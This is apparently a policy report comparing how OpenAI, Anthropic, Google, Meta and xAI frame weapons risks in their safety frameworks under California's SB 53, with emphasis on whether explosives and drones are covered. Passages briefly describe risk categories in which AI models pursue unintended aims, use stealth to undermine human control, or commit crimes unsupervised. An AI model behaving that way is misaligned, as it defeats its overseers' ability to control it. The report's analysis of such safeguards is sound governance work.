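### OpenAI's compliance framework and voluntary policy

Announcing its compliance framework, OpenAI (2026) said that its voluntary Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The compliance framework applies "relevant parts of that approach" to specific legal duties.

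OpenAI says in its compliance framework that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" and doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in the laws. OpenAI can therefore define catastrophic risk more broadly or more narrowly in this voluntary policy than California's law does, and it can apply the policy to models below SB 53's computing threshold.

This relationship partly supports mirroring, because OpenAI first had a way of managing these risks and then wrote a legal document based on it. OpenAI also says that its approach draws on industry best practice and on the responsible scaling policies first proposed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. But someone had to decide which parts of the approach were "relevant", and the legal department has a large role in later decisions of that kind. Safety staff and executives may propose changes to the compliance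 framework, but the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. If the safety team wanted to add explosives, its proposal would go through the legal department, which is the most aware of the penalties for breaking a published promise.

OpenAI also says in the document that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it "may" seek input from external experts. This cautious wording weakens the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI's system cards gave no tiers in four categories, as does the lack of any described tiers for one of them, harmful manipulation. The complaint is stronger for the other three, because OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk and documents the results of its assessments.

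### What served as OpenAI's framework before May

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly which document met SB 53's requirement between January 1 and May 28, 2026, but the Preparedness Framework is the only likely candidate.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February supports this. Nolan reported that the Midas Project treated the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under SB 53. OpenAI disputed what the wording meant and said it was confident that it complied with the law. In its reported statements, OpenAI did not argue that the Preparedness Framework was the wrong document, which would have been a simpler defence. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it.

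If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until May, the company then replaced a policy it had written for its own purposes with one it wrote to satisfy regulators. That material change needs a published justification. OpenAI's announcement said the new document shows how its practices align with the law, but it did not compare the commitments in the two documents, so readers can't tell from it whether the change left the state unable to enforce any earlier commitment.

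### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. The framework also has a tiered system for testing models against these risks, and covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents.

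Anthropic's announcement lists all four CBRN weapon types but doesn't describe the tiers individually, so it's unclear whether each type has its own capability threshold. Some may not, since OpenAI's framework also lists four types but has thresholds for only two. Bloomberg Law included nuclear risks among those that Anthropic's system evaluates, which suggests that Anthropic does more than name them, but the article doesn't give a threshold.

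Like OpenAI, Anthropic has separate documents for legal compliance and for its voluntary policy. It uses the Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The voluntary document is still the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Anthropic says this policy sets out what it believes best practice should be, even when that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require.

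Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy seems to cover fewer types of weapons than its compliance framework. In July 2026, Anthropic said in its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, that the policy's thresholds currently cover chemical and biological weapons. The same page lists radiological and nuclear threats only for the compliance framework. The law may have led Anthropic to cover more weapon types in writing than it had chosen for its own thresholds, although it covered only types that the statute names. The simplest version of anchoring would predict a legal document narrower than the voluntary one.

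Anthropic wrote that SB 53 formalises "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow", and that much of its framework had evolved from things it had done for years. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so it had an interest in describing the law as modest and itself as responsible. But its account is consistent with the federal legislation it proposed earlier in 2025, which would make developers publish how they handle serious risks and named only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since Anthropic had proposed the same list itself, California's list is unlikely to have stopped it from covering explosives.

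### A search for other weapons

OpenAI's framework does not contain the words "explosives", "munitions", "missiles", "drones", "firearms" or "targeting". The closest are "ballistics", in the passage on nuclear weapons, and "targets", which in the cyber tiers means computer systems. The word "weapon" appears only in passages on CBRN.

The search for Anthropic covers the company's descriptions of its framework, which is a weaker test than searching the framework itself. Neither the announcement nor the Transparency Hub's account of how Anthropic identifies and assesses risks mentions any of the six terms.

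| | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's descriptions of its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Named, with tiers 2 and 3 | Named |
| Chemical weapons | Named, with tier 2 | Named |
| Radiological weapons | Named, with no tier | Named |
| Nuclear weapons | Named, with no tier | Named |
| Explosives, munitions, missiles, drones, firearms | Not named | Not named |
| Autonomous targeting | Not named, but loss of control includes unsupervised murder and assault | Not named, but loss of control is a category |

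The evidence that explosives are not covered is strongest for OpenAI, because it lists four categories in its framework and says these are what its definition "currently addresses". Explosives are not among them, so OpenAI makes no commitment about them in that document. The word search alone would be weaker evidence, since a framework could cover bombs under a general phrase such as "mass-casualty attacks", but OpenAI uses no such phrase. Its tier 2 refers to "chemical threats", which under a CBRN heading naturally means poisons, not explosives.

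OpenAI may test its models on explosives without disclosing it. The company says that its internal practices sometimes go beyond legal requirements. Its incident response plan has "a broad scope" that covers more kinds of incident than those it must report, so it might investigate a bombing that the law does not make reportable. The fuller safety framework that OpenAI keeps for the European code could also contain more about weapons than the public summary. The California version is less likely to have a secret section, because SB 53 requires companies to describe what they redact, and OpenAI's document has no such description.

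OpenAI also doesn't explain why its framework leaves out explosives. It might have decided that bomb-making instructions are so easy to find that a model adds little. It might have thought usage rules and refusals were enough, worried about penalties, or never discussed explosives in connection with the framework. It does explain why there is no nuclear tier, probably because readers of the statute would expect one, whereas they wouldn't look for a section on explosives.

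The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies, also treats military use separately from safety frameworks. In 2026 it added military use of AI to its index under "current harms", after reporting that AI-enabled targeting had featured prominently in the US campaign against Iran. AI companies and the people who grade them both know about AI and conventional weapons, but they deal with the subject mostly outside the frameworks.

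### Revisions up to December 2026

Neither company appears to have added a conventional weapon to its framework by December 2026. OpenAI promised to record material updates to its framework, and the reasons for them, in a changelog within 30 days, and the framework has no changelog entries. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, found only formatting changes to OpenAI's announcement page on September 10, but the framework is a separate file.

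Anthropic's December 2025 announcement doesn't mention harmful manipulation, but by July 2026 the company was including it among the risks its framework covers. Anthropic may have revised the framework, or the announcement may have been incomplete. If the announcement left out a whole category, it could also have left out a weapon, although Anthropic would have had good reason to mention any weapons it covered beyond those the law requires. Anthropic updated its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), more visibly, and the current version took effect on July 8.

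Both compliance frameworks are due for their first yearly review around the turn of the year. OpenAI committed to assess its framework within 12 months of SB 53 taking effect, or by January 1, 2027. Its legal department will consider factors including changes in law, new model capabilities, incidents affecting the industry, and new industry best practices and standards. An attack with conventional weapons that involved a model would count as such an incident, and a competitor's decision to cover explosives might count as a new best practice. New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives neither company a legal reason to add a weapon because it lists the same weapons as SB 53.

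## What other developers' current frameworks say about weapons

Google, Meta and xAI have each published or updated a safety framework since September 2025, but none sets a capability threshold for a conventional weapon. Meta comes closest, with a scenario in which someone uses an AI model to kill people with a swarm of drones, but it says the methods for testing this are too immature for a threshold. xAI, which makes the Grok models, promises extra safeguards against "large-scale violence" of any kind, without naming a conventional weapon. The only weapons Google's framework covers are CBRN weapons.

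### The three documents and SB 53

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, 2026, is version 3.1 of a policy that the company began in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, announced version 3.0 a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Version 3.1 was probably still current in late September 2026, when *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described the same capability levels and security standard.

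Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated April 7, 2026. The next day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called it a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the company's earlier policy. xAI (2025) dated its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

Only xAI states that its framework is meant to satisfy SB 53. xAI says the framework "complies with" the act and copies the main part of the act's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote, without the exclusions.

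Much of Meta's framework matches SB 53, though Meta doesn't name the act. Meta treats a model as "frontier" if training took at least 10^26 operations, and it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. It promises to review the framework every year, to publish a justification when it makes changes and, as appropriate, to give authorities summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Meta goes further than the act by covering models below the computing threshold if they are likely to be unusually capable in one of its risk areas.

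Google's framework refers to SB 53 only through a link to Anthropic's page about the act, in a footnote listing other companies' frameworks. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, noted that Google doesn't appear to have published a separate compliance framework, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. The author tentatively welcomed this because GovAI researchers had argued that separate documents were unnecessary.

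Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* seems likely to be its framework under SB 53 as well. If so, Google can't keep wider commitments in a separate voluntary policy, as OpenAI and Anthropic can, and adding a threshold for explosives would probably expose it to penalties. Google therefore has a somewhat stronger incentive than OpenAI or Anthropic to keep its list of weapons short.

### Five frameworks compared

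The table compares the three documents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks. The last column gives search results for "explosives", "munitions", "missiles", "drones", "firearms" and "targeting", counting a word only if it refers to a weapon or a physical attack, so Meta's references to scammers targeting victims don't count. Cyber weapons are left out because SB 53 deals with cyberattacks separately. Anthropic's row relies on the company's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) and its later descriptions.

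| Developer and date | Says it serves SB 53 | Weapons named | Weapons with a threshold | Harm it guards against | Search words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 17, 2026 | No | CBRN | CBRN as one group | "Severe" harm, with no figure | None |
| Meta, April 7, 2026 | No | CBRN and drones | Chemical and biological | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" harm, with no figure | Drones |
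| xAI, December 30, 2025 | Yes | CBRN | Chemical and biological, as a limit on how often the model answers | Serious injury to people, property or national security, including SB 53's catastrophic risk | None |
| OpenAI, May 28, 2026 | Yes | CBRN | Chemical and biological | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None |
| Anthropic, December 19, 2025 | Yes | CBRN | Unclear | SB 53's catastrophic risks | None |

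The three companies that say they are complying with SB 53 all use its definition of harm or its figures. Google and Meta use words such as "severe" and "devastating", which give them more room to decide whether an attack is large enough to count. For example, Google might or might not call a bombing that killed 60 people severe.

### Google's single threshold for CBRN

A model reaches Google's main CBRN threshold when it provides "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds to expected harm "at severe scale". "Uplift" is help beyond what these actors would have without generative AI. In version 3.1, Google added a lower threshold for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

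If a model reaches either threshold, Google develops safeguards and tests how well they work. It releases the model outside the company only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. At the higher threshold, that body also needs a safety case, a structured argument that Google has reduced the risk enough.

Google is the only one of the five whose thresholds clearly cover all four CBRN types. OpenAI and Meta have no thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons, and xAI's limit applies only to biology and chemistry. But Google doesn't describe its reference scenarios, so all of them could involve pathogens and nerve agents. The wording of its thresholds covers help with a dirty bomb, for example, but doesn't establish that Google tests for it.

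Google also doesn't define "severe" or "significant". The GovAI author criticised this because the two CBRN thresholds differ only in these words. The difference matters for a dirty bomb, which would probably kill few people outside the blast but could make part of a city very expensive to clean up. SB 53 would count such damage if it exceeded $1 billion. Google doesn't explain how it weighs property damage against deaths.

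Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't repeat SB 53's list of crimes by unsupervised models. Its nearest category is misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The threshold concerns a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control. An obedient agent with an armed drone fits neither this category nor OpenAI's loss of control category well.

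Google says it chose its risk areas because early research suggested that significant or severe risks were most likely to arise there. It continues to look for other risk areas and will update its approach "as appropriate". The framework doesn't list the risks Google considered and rejected, so readers can't tell from it whether the company assessed explosives or drones.

### How Meta decides what to include

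Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, rather than from a list of weapons. For each outcome, it works out the scenarios that could lead there and the abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible, then tests the model for those abilities. If releasing the model "could substantially contribute" to any scenario, Meta rates it "high" risk and releases it only with safeguards that bring the risk down.

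Meta currently applies this process to cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It has three outcomes for chemical and biological weapons:

- People with low or moderate skills gain access to known weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled people gain access to high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones.
- Highly skilled people develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

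These outcomes resemble OpenAI's tiers, which also name only biological weapons at the highest level.

An approach that starts from outcomes could admit any weapon, and Meta says it will include other risks that its threat modelling identifies if they meet four criteria. It lists serious incidents and near misses among the sources for that modelling, so a bombing that involved an AI model could prompt it to consider explosives. Meta doesn't apply the criteria to bombs itself, but the railway station bombing gives an idea of how they would work:

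- **Plausible.** Meta must be able to identify a path to the outcome and simulate at least part of it. Tests of whether a model gives useful bomb-making advice would probably qualify.
- **Catastrophic.** The harm must be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Sixty deaths might not be enough, since Meta gives no figure.
- **Net new.** Existing tools without general-purpose AI must not already make the outcome possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
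- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the effects immediately, or have no feasible way to repair the harm. A bomb meets this criterion easily.

The "net new" criterion is the hardest for explosives to meet, because people built bombs that killed dozens long before AI models existed. Meta could still decide that a bombing qualifies if a model let an untrained person do what had previously taken an expert. To decide this, Meta would have to compare people using the model with people using search engines and manuals. SB 53 has a similar filter, which excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form.

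The criteria give companies a reason other than the law to leave out explosives. A company that cared only about what AI adds could reasonably prioritize nerve agents over pipe bombs, because far more people can already make a pipe bomb. This supports mirroring, or at least counts against the idea that only a fear of penalties keeps explosives out.

### Meta's drone scenario

Meta's framework has a separate section for "emerging" outcomes, which might be catastrophic but which Meta can't yet measure well enough to include in its thresholds. One of them is "physical autonomy", meaning AI that controls machines in the physical world. Meta's sample scenario is someone automating machinery, "e.g., swarms of commercial drones", to injure or kill people or destroy infrastructure much more easily than human operators could. The model would have to control the devices and direct them toward a malicious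 purpose after a person gave the first instruction.

This scenario is a form of autonomous targeting, because a person starts the attack but the model carries it out without supervision. Meta covers only malicious use of commercial drones. It doesn't discuss armed forces using a model to choose targets, or a model that just recommends targets to a person. It also doesn't say how the drones would kill or name any explosive or other munition they might carry.

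Meta suggests it could test for this risk by first giving the model a simple goal in a simulated environment, such as flying a drone from down the street and landing it on a particular piece of furniture in a house. If the model couldn't do this, or write software to do it, it probably couldn't do it in the real world either, and Meta could rule out the risk. If the model succeeded at moderately complex tasks, Meta could repeat the test in a controlled physical environment.

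The test would use publicly available control software. Meta assumes that an attacker with much better private software would also have the resources to build a specialised model or fly the drones manually, and so wouldn't need Meta's model. The test would also disregard software that could carry out the attack almost as well without the model. This is a sensible way to isolate what the model adds, but it might miss an attacker who obtained good software cheaply and lacked only a model to plan the attack.

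Meta uses "may" and "could" for each step and commits to none of them. Because it hasn't set a threshold, a model wouldn't receive a "high" rating for being able to direct a drone swarm. Meta might still publish new information about such a model, since it gives robotics control as an example of a change that could require a new preparedness report (its name for a system card).

Meta's drone scenario may draw on SB 53. Meta describes the model as operating with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and SB 53 uses the same phrase in its clause on unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes. New York and Illinois copied that clause, but only California's was in force when Meta published its framework. Meta added physical autonomy in the same revision, according to its change log.

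Meta therefore probably took the wording from SB 53 or from a document based on it. If the clause also gave Meta the idea of covering drones, the law brought a conventional weapon into a framework without naming one. Or Meta's safety staff may have already decided to cover drones, and its lawyers supplied familiar wording. Neither explanation supports the claim that the law narrowed Meta's framework, since the drone scenario is an addition. But because the scenario has no threshold, Meta accepted little legal risk by adding it.

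### xAI's general promise about violence

xAI's framework covers weapons under a general phrase, which a word search can miss. Under the framework, xAI's models apply "heightened safeguards" to requests that pose a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence, terrorism, or the use or development of weapons of mass destruction. The framework's example is a request for step-by-step instructions for committing mass violence. If the bomber in the railway station case told Grok his plan and asked for instructions, this commitment would cover his request.

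SB 53 doesn't require xAI to make that promise. xAI says the risks it discusses include catastrophic risk but are "not limited to" it, though it focuses particularly on requests that pose a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. This focus is the clearest sign in any of the three documents that the definition affected a developer's priorities, but xAI's framework still covers conventional attacks.

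xAI also allows exceptions. Its models may answer such requests from vetted users, such as safety auditors and large business customers, or when the information is "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". The exception for public information could cover a lot of bomb-making advice. xAI doesn't explain who decides what is easily available, or whether a model that gathers scattered information into a clear set of instructions still qualifies.

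The more specific parts of the framework concern biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. xAI lists steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon at which it restricts help, such as getting around export controls on equipment or producing a listed pathogen. It uses filters to detect conversations about these steps. It measures dangerous knowledge with four benchmarks:

- the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions on practical laboratory work with viruses
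- the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity
- BioLP-bench, which asks a model to find mistakes in biological laboratory procedures
- Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges

None of them tests knowledge of explosives, missiles or drones. xAI says it uses its benchmarks to measure resistance to "facilitating large-scale violence" as well as to weapons of mass destruction, but the tests it lists don't cover violence with conventional weapons. US federal criminal law counts an ordinary bomb as a weapon of mass destruction, so a lawyer could argue that xAI's filters for weapons of mass destruction should cover bombs. xAI doesn't describe any filter that does.

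xAI's numeric threshold also works differently from the others. It built a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It deploys a system only if the system answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions. This measures how reliably a model refuses, but not how much it knows. A very dangerous model with good refusals could pass, and so could an ignorant model. SB 53 asks developers how they identify models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which a refusal rate doesn't answer.

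The Future of Life Institute's grading panel gave xAI's safety framework a D, compared with a C for Google DeepMind's and a C- for Meta's. The institute complained that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to its deployment decisions. xAI presents its limit as a condition for deployment, but it also says that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh a risk that a benchmark identifies. Even for biological and chemical weapons, where xAI's threshold is a precise number, the limit is therefore weaker than it looks.

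### Why radiological and nuclear weapons have few thresholds

Meta and xAI name radiological and nuclear weapons but, like OpenAI, don't set a threshold for them. Meta says this is because "materials access" limits nuclear risk more than expert knowledge does. Meta lists both types as emerging areas and says it will continue to consult experts about whether and how to test for them.

xAI says its assessments so far show that its models don't substantially increase the likelihood of someone misusing nuclear or radiological materials. It is "reasonably confident" that it didn't train the models on secret nuclear information, because governments protect such information. It adds that security controls on nuclear material would prevent anyone from acting on what a model told them. xAI doesn't describe the assessments.

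Like OpenAI's, these arguments are much weaker for radiological weapons, because hospitals and factories use strong radioactive sources. Neither company gives a separate reason for setting no radiological threshold.

The gaps suggest that Meta and xAI, like OpenAI, didn't take their thresholds from SB 53. They set thresholds where they believe a model's knowledge would help an attacker most, and cite physical obstacles as the reason for leaving out other weapons. The physical obstacles to building a conventional bomb are much smaller than those to building a nuclear weapon, so a developer that wanted to leave out explosives would need to cite the public availability of instructions instead.

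None of the three frameworks discusses selling models to armed forces. Google's and Meta's mention states, but as potential attackers. The omission is noticeable because the Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have both moved away from earlier bans on military applications.

### Developers outside the comparison

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR that predates Google's and Meta's 2026 updates, listed twelve developers with safety policies. Besides the five in the table, they were Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Microsoft's policy is called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the same title OpenAI later gave its compliance framework. Amazon's is the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

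The comparison of five developers doesn't cover the contents of these seven policies, so one of them might name a conventional weapon. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all easily exceed SB 53's revenue threshold, so each must publish a framework if it has trained a model above the computing threshold. The smaller companies might have only the lighter duties, or none.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and found that three of them, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had not published a framework. It also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Any of the four might have published something since the institute stopped collecting evidence in June.

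It isn't clear that SB 53 requires any of them to publish a framework. Alibaba easily meets the revenue test, for example, but its obligation also depends on computing power. The five American companies that the institute graded had all published frameworks, so the graded developers without one are all companies whose coverage is uncertain.

### Conventional weapons in the five frameworks

Of the five developers in the table, only Meta names a conventional weapon in its framework. It gives commercial drones as an example in a scenario that it hasn't yet adopted as a formal risk. xAI's promise about large-scale violence could cover attacks with any weapon but doesn't name one. None of the five uses the words "explosives", "munitions", "missiles" or "firearms" in the material compared.

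The frameworks from Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI set out their thresholds, and none of these is for a conventional weapon. Anthropic's descriptions are less detailed, but they don't mention one either. One framework names a conventional weapon, but none is known to set a threshold for one.

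## Voluntary safety policies before and after the laws

None of the five current frameworks is known to set a threshold for a conventional weapon. Developers' older policies covered no more weapons than the current frameworks do, which suggests that SB 53 did not cause this omission. By the time Newsom signed the act in September 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies, and none listed explosives, missiles, drones or any other conventional weapon as a risk to assess. Six listed all four CBRN types, and the rest listed fewer.

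Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the oldest of these policies. Since SB 53 took effect, Anthropic has removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy's thresholds, even though the law names both. OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed its policy since then.

### The first two policies

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy on September 19, 2023. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. When Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, it was planning safeguards meant to prevent misuse of CBRN technologies in particular, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's summary of the main changes between the two versions includes a new threshold for models that speed up AI development but no new weapon type, so version 1.0 probably covered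 the same weapons.

In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI said that a new team called Preparedness would track CBRN risks along with cyberattacks, persuasion and models that copy themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. It graded each risk at four levels, which for CBRN were:

- **Low:** the model is about as useful as textbooks or a search engine.
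- **Medium:** it helps people who are already experts to create a known threat.
- **High:** it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or helps someone with basic training to create a CBRN threat.
- **Critical:** it helps anyone create a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process of making one without human intervention.

OpenAI committed to deploying only models it rated medium or below after adding safeguards. The levels applied to all four weapon types, though OpenAI was already more worried about biological and chemical weapons because their materials are easier to get.

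OpenAI tried to choose the smallest set of categories that would give warning of any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophe it hadn't thought of. The list did not include conventional weapons, and OpenAI didn't discuss them.

Both policies are older than SB 53 and SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic harm from AI that became public in February 2024.

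### Opposite changes in spring 2025

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic released version 2.1 of its policy, which added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by designing new weapons. The policy already had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. The list of weapons stayed the same. Version 2.2, released in May, only changed which insiders the company's security measures had to stop, and it was still in force when Newsom signed SB 53.

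OpenAI went in the opposite direction two weeks after Anthropic's March update. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set thresholds only for "tracked categories", which still included biological and chemical weapons. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

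OpenAI repeated its 2025 reasons for having no nuclear threshold in its compliance framework thirteen months later. For radiological weapons, it also argued that nuclear risks were likely to be much more severe and so deserved priority in its research. That is a better argument for leaving out dirty bombs than the physical barriers are, since a dirty bomb might not kill enough people to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

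That definition was one of five criteria a risk had to meet before OpenAI would track it. Four closely resemble the criteria in Meta's current framework, and OpenAI acknowledged that an earlier version of Meta's policy had partly influenced its own. The fifth was that OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The railway station bombing, with 60 deaths, would exceed SB 53's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

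OpenAI said its other safety work dealt with many harms below this level, so leaving a weapon out of the framework didn't mean ignoring it. But five months before SB 53 became law, the company's definition of severe harm excluded nearly all attacks with conventional weapons, and it had cut the types of weapons it tracked from four to two. That cut is hard to explain as preparation for the law, which names nuclear weapons and so gave OpenAI no reason to drop them.

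### Twelve policies after the Seoul summit

Most of the other policies followed an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish such policies. Four more companies joined later. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published such a policy.

METR compared the policies by looking for nine common elements and quoting the relevant passages. All twelve described safeguards for deploying models, and eleven described security for model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, while those of the South Korean company Naver, the Canadian company Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA did not.

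METR also listed each policy's threat models, meaning the ways a model could plausibly lead to catastrophic harm. Sorted by weapon type, they look like this:

| Weapons among the listed threat models | Policies |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Chemical and biological | OpenAI, Meta, Naver |
| Biological | Magic, G42 |
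| None | Cohere |

METR's list covers the seven developers whose policies were missing from the comparison of current frameworks, and it includes no conventional weapons for any of them. METR was summarising, so it might have left out a passing mention of explosives, but it very probably would have included a full threat model for bombs or armed drones.

Developers in the same row of the table didn't always make the same commitments. Microsoft described four levels of CBRN capability, much as OpenAI had in 2023. Amazon set a single CBRN threshold, for a model that gives interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably make and use such a weapon. NVIDIA named CBRN as a potential risk without setting a threshold. xAI's limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions was already in its August 2025 policy, so xAI didn't create it for SB 53.

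Magic, a startup that builds coding models, listed help with biological weapons as "potentially" a concern. Cohere didn't list weapons. The malicious uses it listed were malware and child sexual exploitation, and it also included discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

The weapons lists in the pre-law policies therefore differed only in how many of the four CBRN types they included. SB 53's list matches the longest one in the table. Five of the twelve companies listed only some of the four types, so if lawmakers took their list from company policies, they chose a broad one.

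### How developers chose their risks

A company that considered covering explosives before 2025 and decided against it would have done so for reasons unrelated to SB 53. Two reviews looked at how developers chose which weapons to cover.

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' policies with the risk management steps in the European Union's code of practice. It used the versions in force just before Newsom signed SB 53, the latest of which was Google DeepMind's, dated September 22, 2025. Three Chinese companies had no policy the institute could find. The other five chose their risks in different ways:

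- **Anthropic** used commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters, public research, internal discussions and talks with other companies through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It considered highly persuasive models but decided that the risk was not yet well enough understood to include.
- **OpenAI** named much the same sources as in its later compliance framework, including "relevant legal and policy mandates".
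- **Google DeepMind** already relied on "early research" and didn't describe a formal method.
- **Meta** already worked back from catastrophic outcomes, and held workshops with experts to find new ones.
- **xAI** didn't set out a formal process.

The institute's account of these choices mentions law only once, in OpenAI's reference to legal mandates. That reference shows that a statute could have influenced OpenAI's list, but OpenAI published the list in April 2025, before SB 53 was a legal mandate.

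SaferAI, which evaluates how AI companies manage risk, did a more detailed review. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave their reasoning and any supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best score any developer achieved on each criterion would have reached 51 percent.

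The median score for risk identification, the part of the review that matters most for weapons scope, was 16 percent. Stelling and colleagues found that policies focused on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks, and most companies scored near zero for committing to look for unidentified risks. The Future of Life Institute was somewhat more generous, counting adversarial testing and rewards for people who find flaws as ways for Anthropic and OpenAI to discover unknown threats. These methods are better at finding ways around a safeguard than at finding a missing category of weapon, so the lower scores seem more relevant to explosives.

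Stelling and colleagues based the SaferAI scores on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, and acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgment. A company could have studied bomb-making advice carefully and left it out of its policy without saying so. Based on the written evidence, though, most developers started with a short list of familiar dangers and did little to look beyond it.

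The developers also borrowed from each other. In its 2023 policy, OpenAI praised the companies and organisations that had published responsible scaling policies. Its 2025 policy used criteria partly based on Meta's and added reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, similar to Anthropic's. If companies were copying one another, their lists of covered weapons could have become similar without any law.

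### Developers outside the American laws' reach

SB 53 probably doesn't apply to G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, or to Naver, although that depends on how much computing power they use and where they offer their models. They therefore provide a rough comparison. If companies left conventional weapons out of their safety policies because they feared California's penalties, companies with little to fear from California might have included them.

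G42 listed biological threats and cyberattacks. Its concern about weapons was that a model could help someone with only introductory biology experience make biological weapons, or make it easier to design much more harmful ones. Naver gave "biochemical weaponization" as an example of misuse. Both lists are shorter than SB 53's.

This is weak evidence against anchoring because it comes from only two companies. Both signed the Seoul commitments, so they were drawing on the same international discussion as their American competitors. They may also have less capable models and fewer safety staff, which would explain a short list even if the law had no influence. Cohere, also outside the United States, lists no weapons, but its policy focuses on risks in particular business uses, so it is a poor comparison for companies worried about catastrophe.

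The comparison also covers only policies that companies chose before SB 53 took effect. Later versions of the same policies would be a better test. If G42 or Naver added explosives in 2027 while the American developers did not, that would support the idea that California's definition discourages developers from adding weapons.

### Anthropic's policy since SB 53

Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0, the first issued with the law in force, no longer covered radiological or nuclear weapons in its weapons thresholds. In the threshold for attackers with basic training, Anthropic kept most of the wording but replaced "CBRN weapons" with "chemical and/or biological weapons".

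| Kind of attacker | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training | CBRN weapons | Chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Unchanged |
| Well-resourced teams | CBRN weapons, for state programmes | Chemical and biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Chemical and biological weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than COVID-19's |

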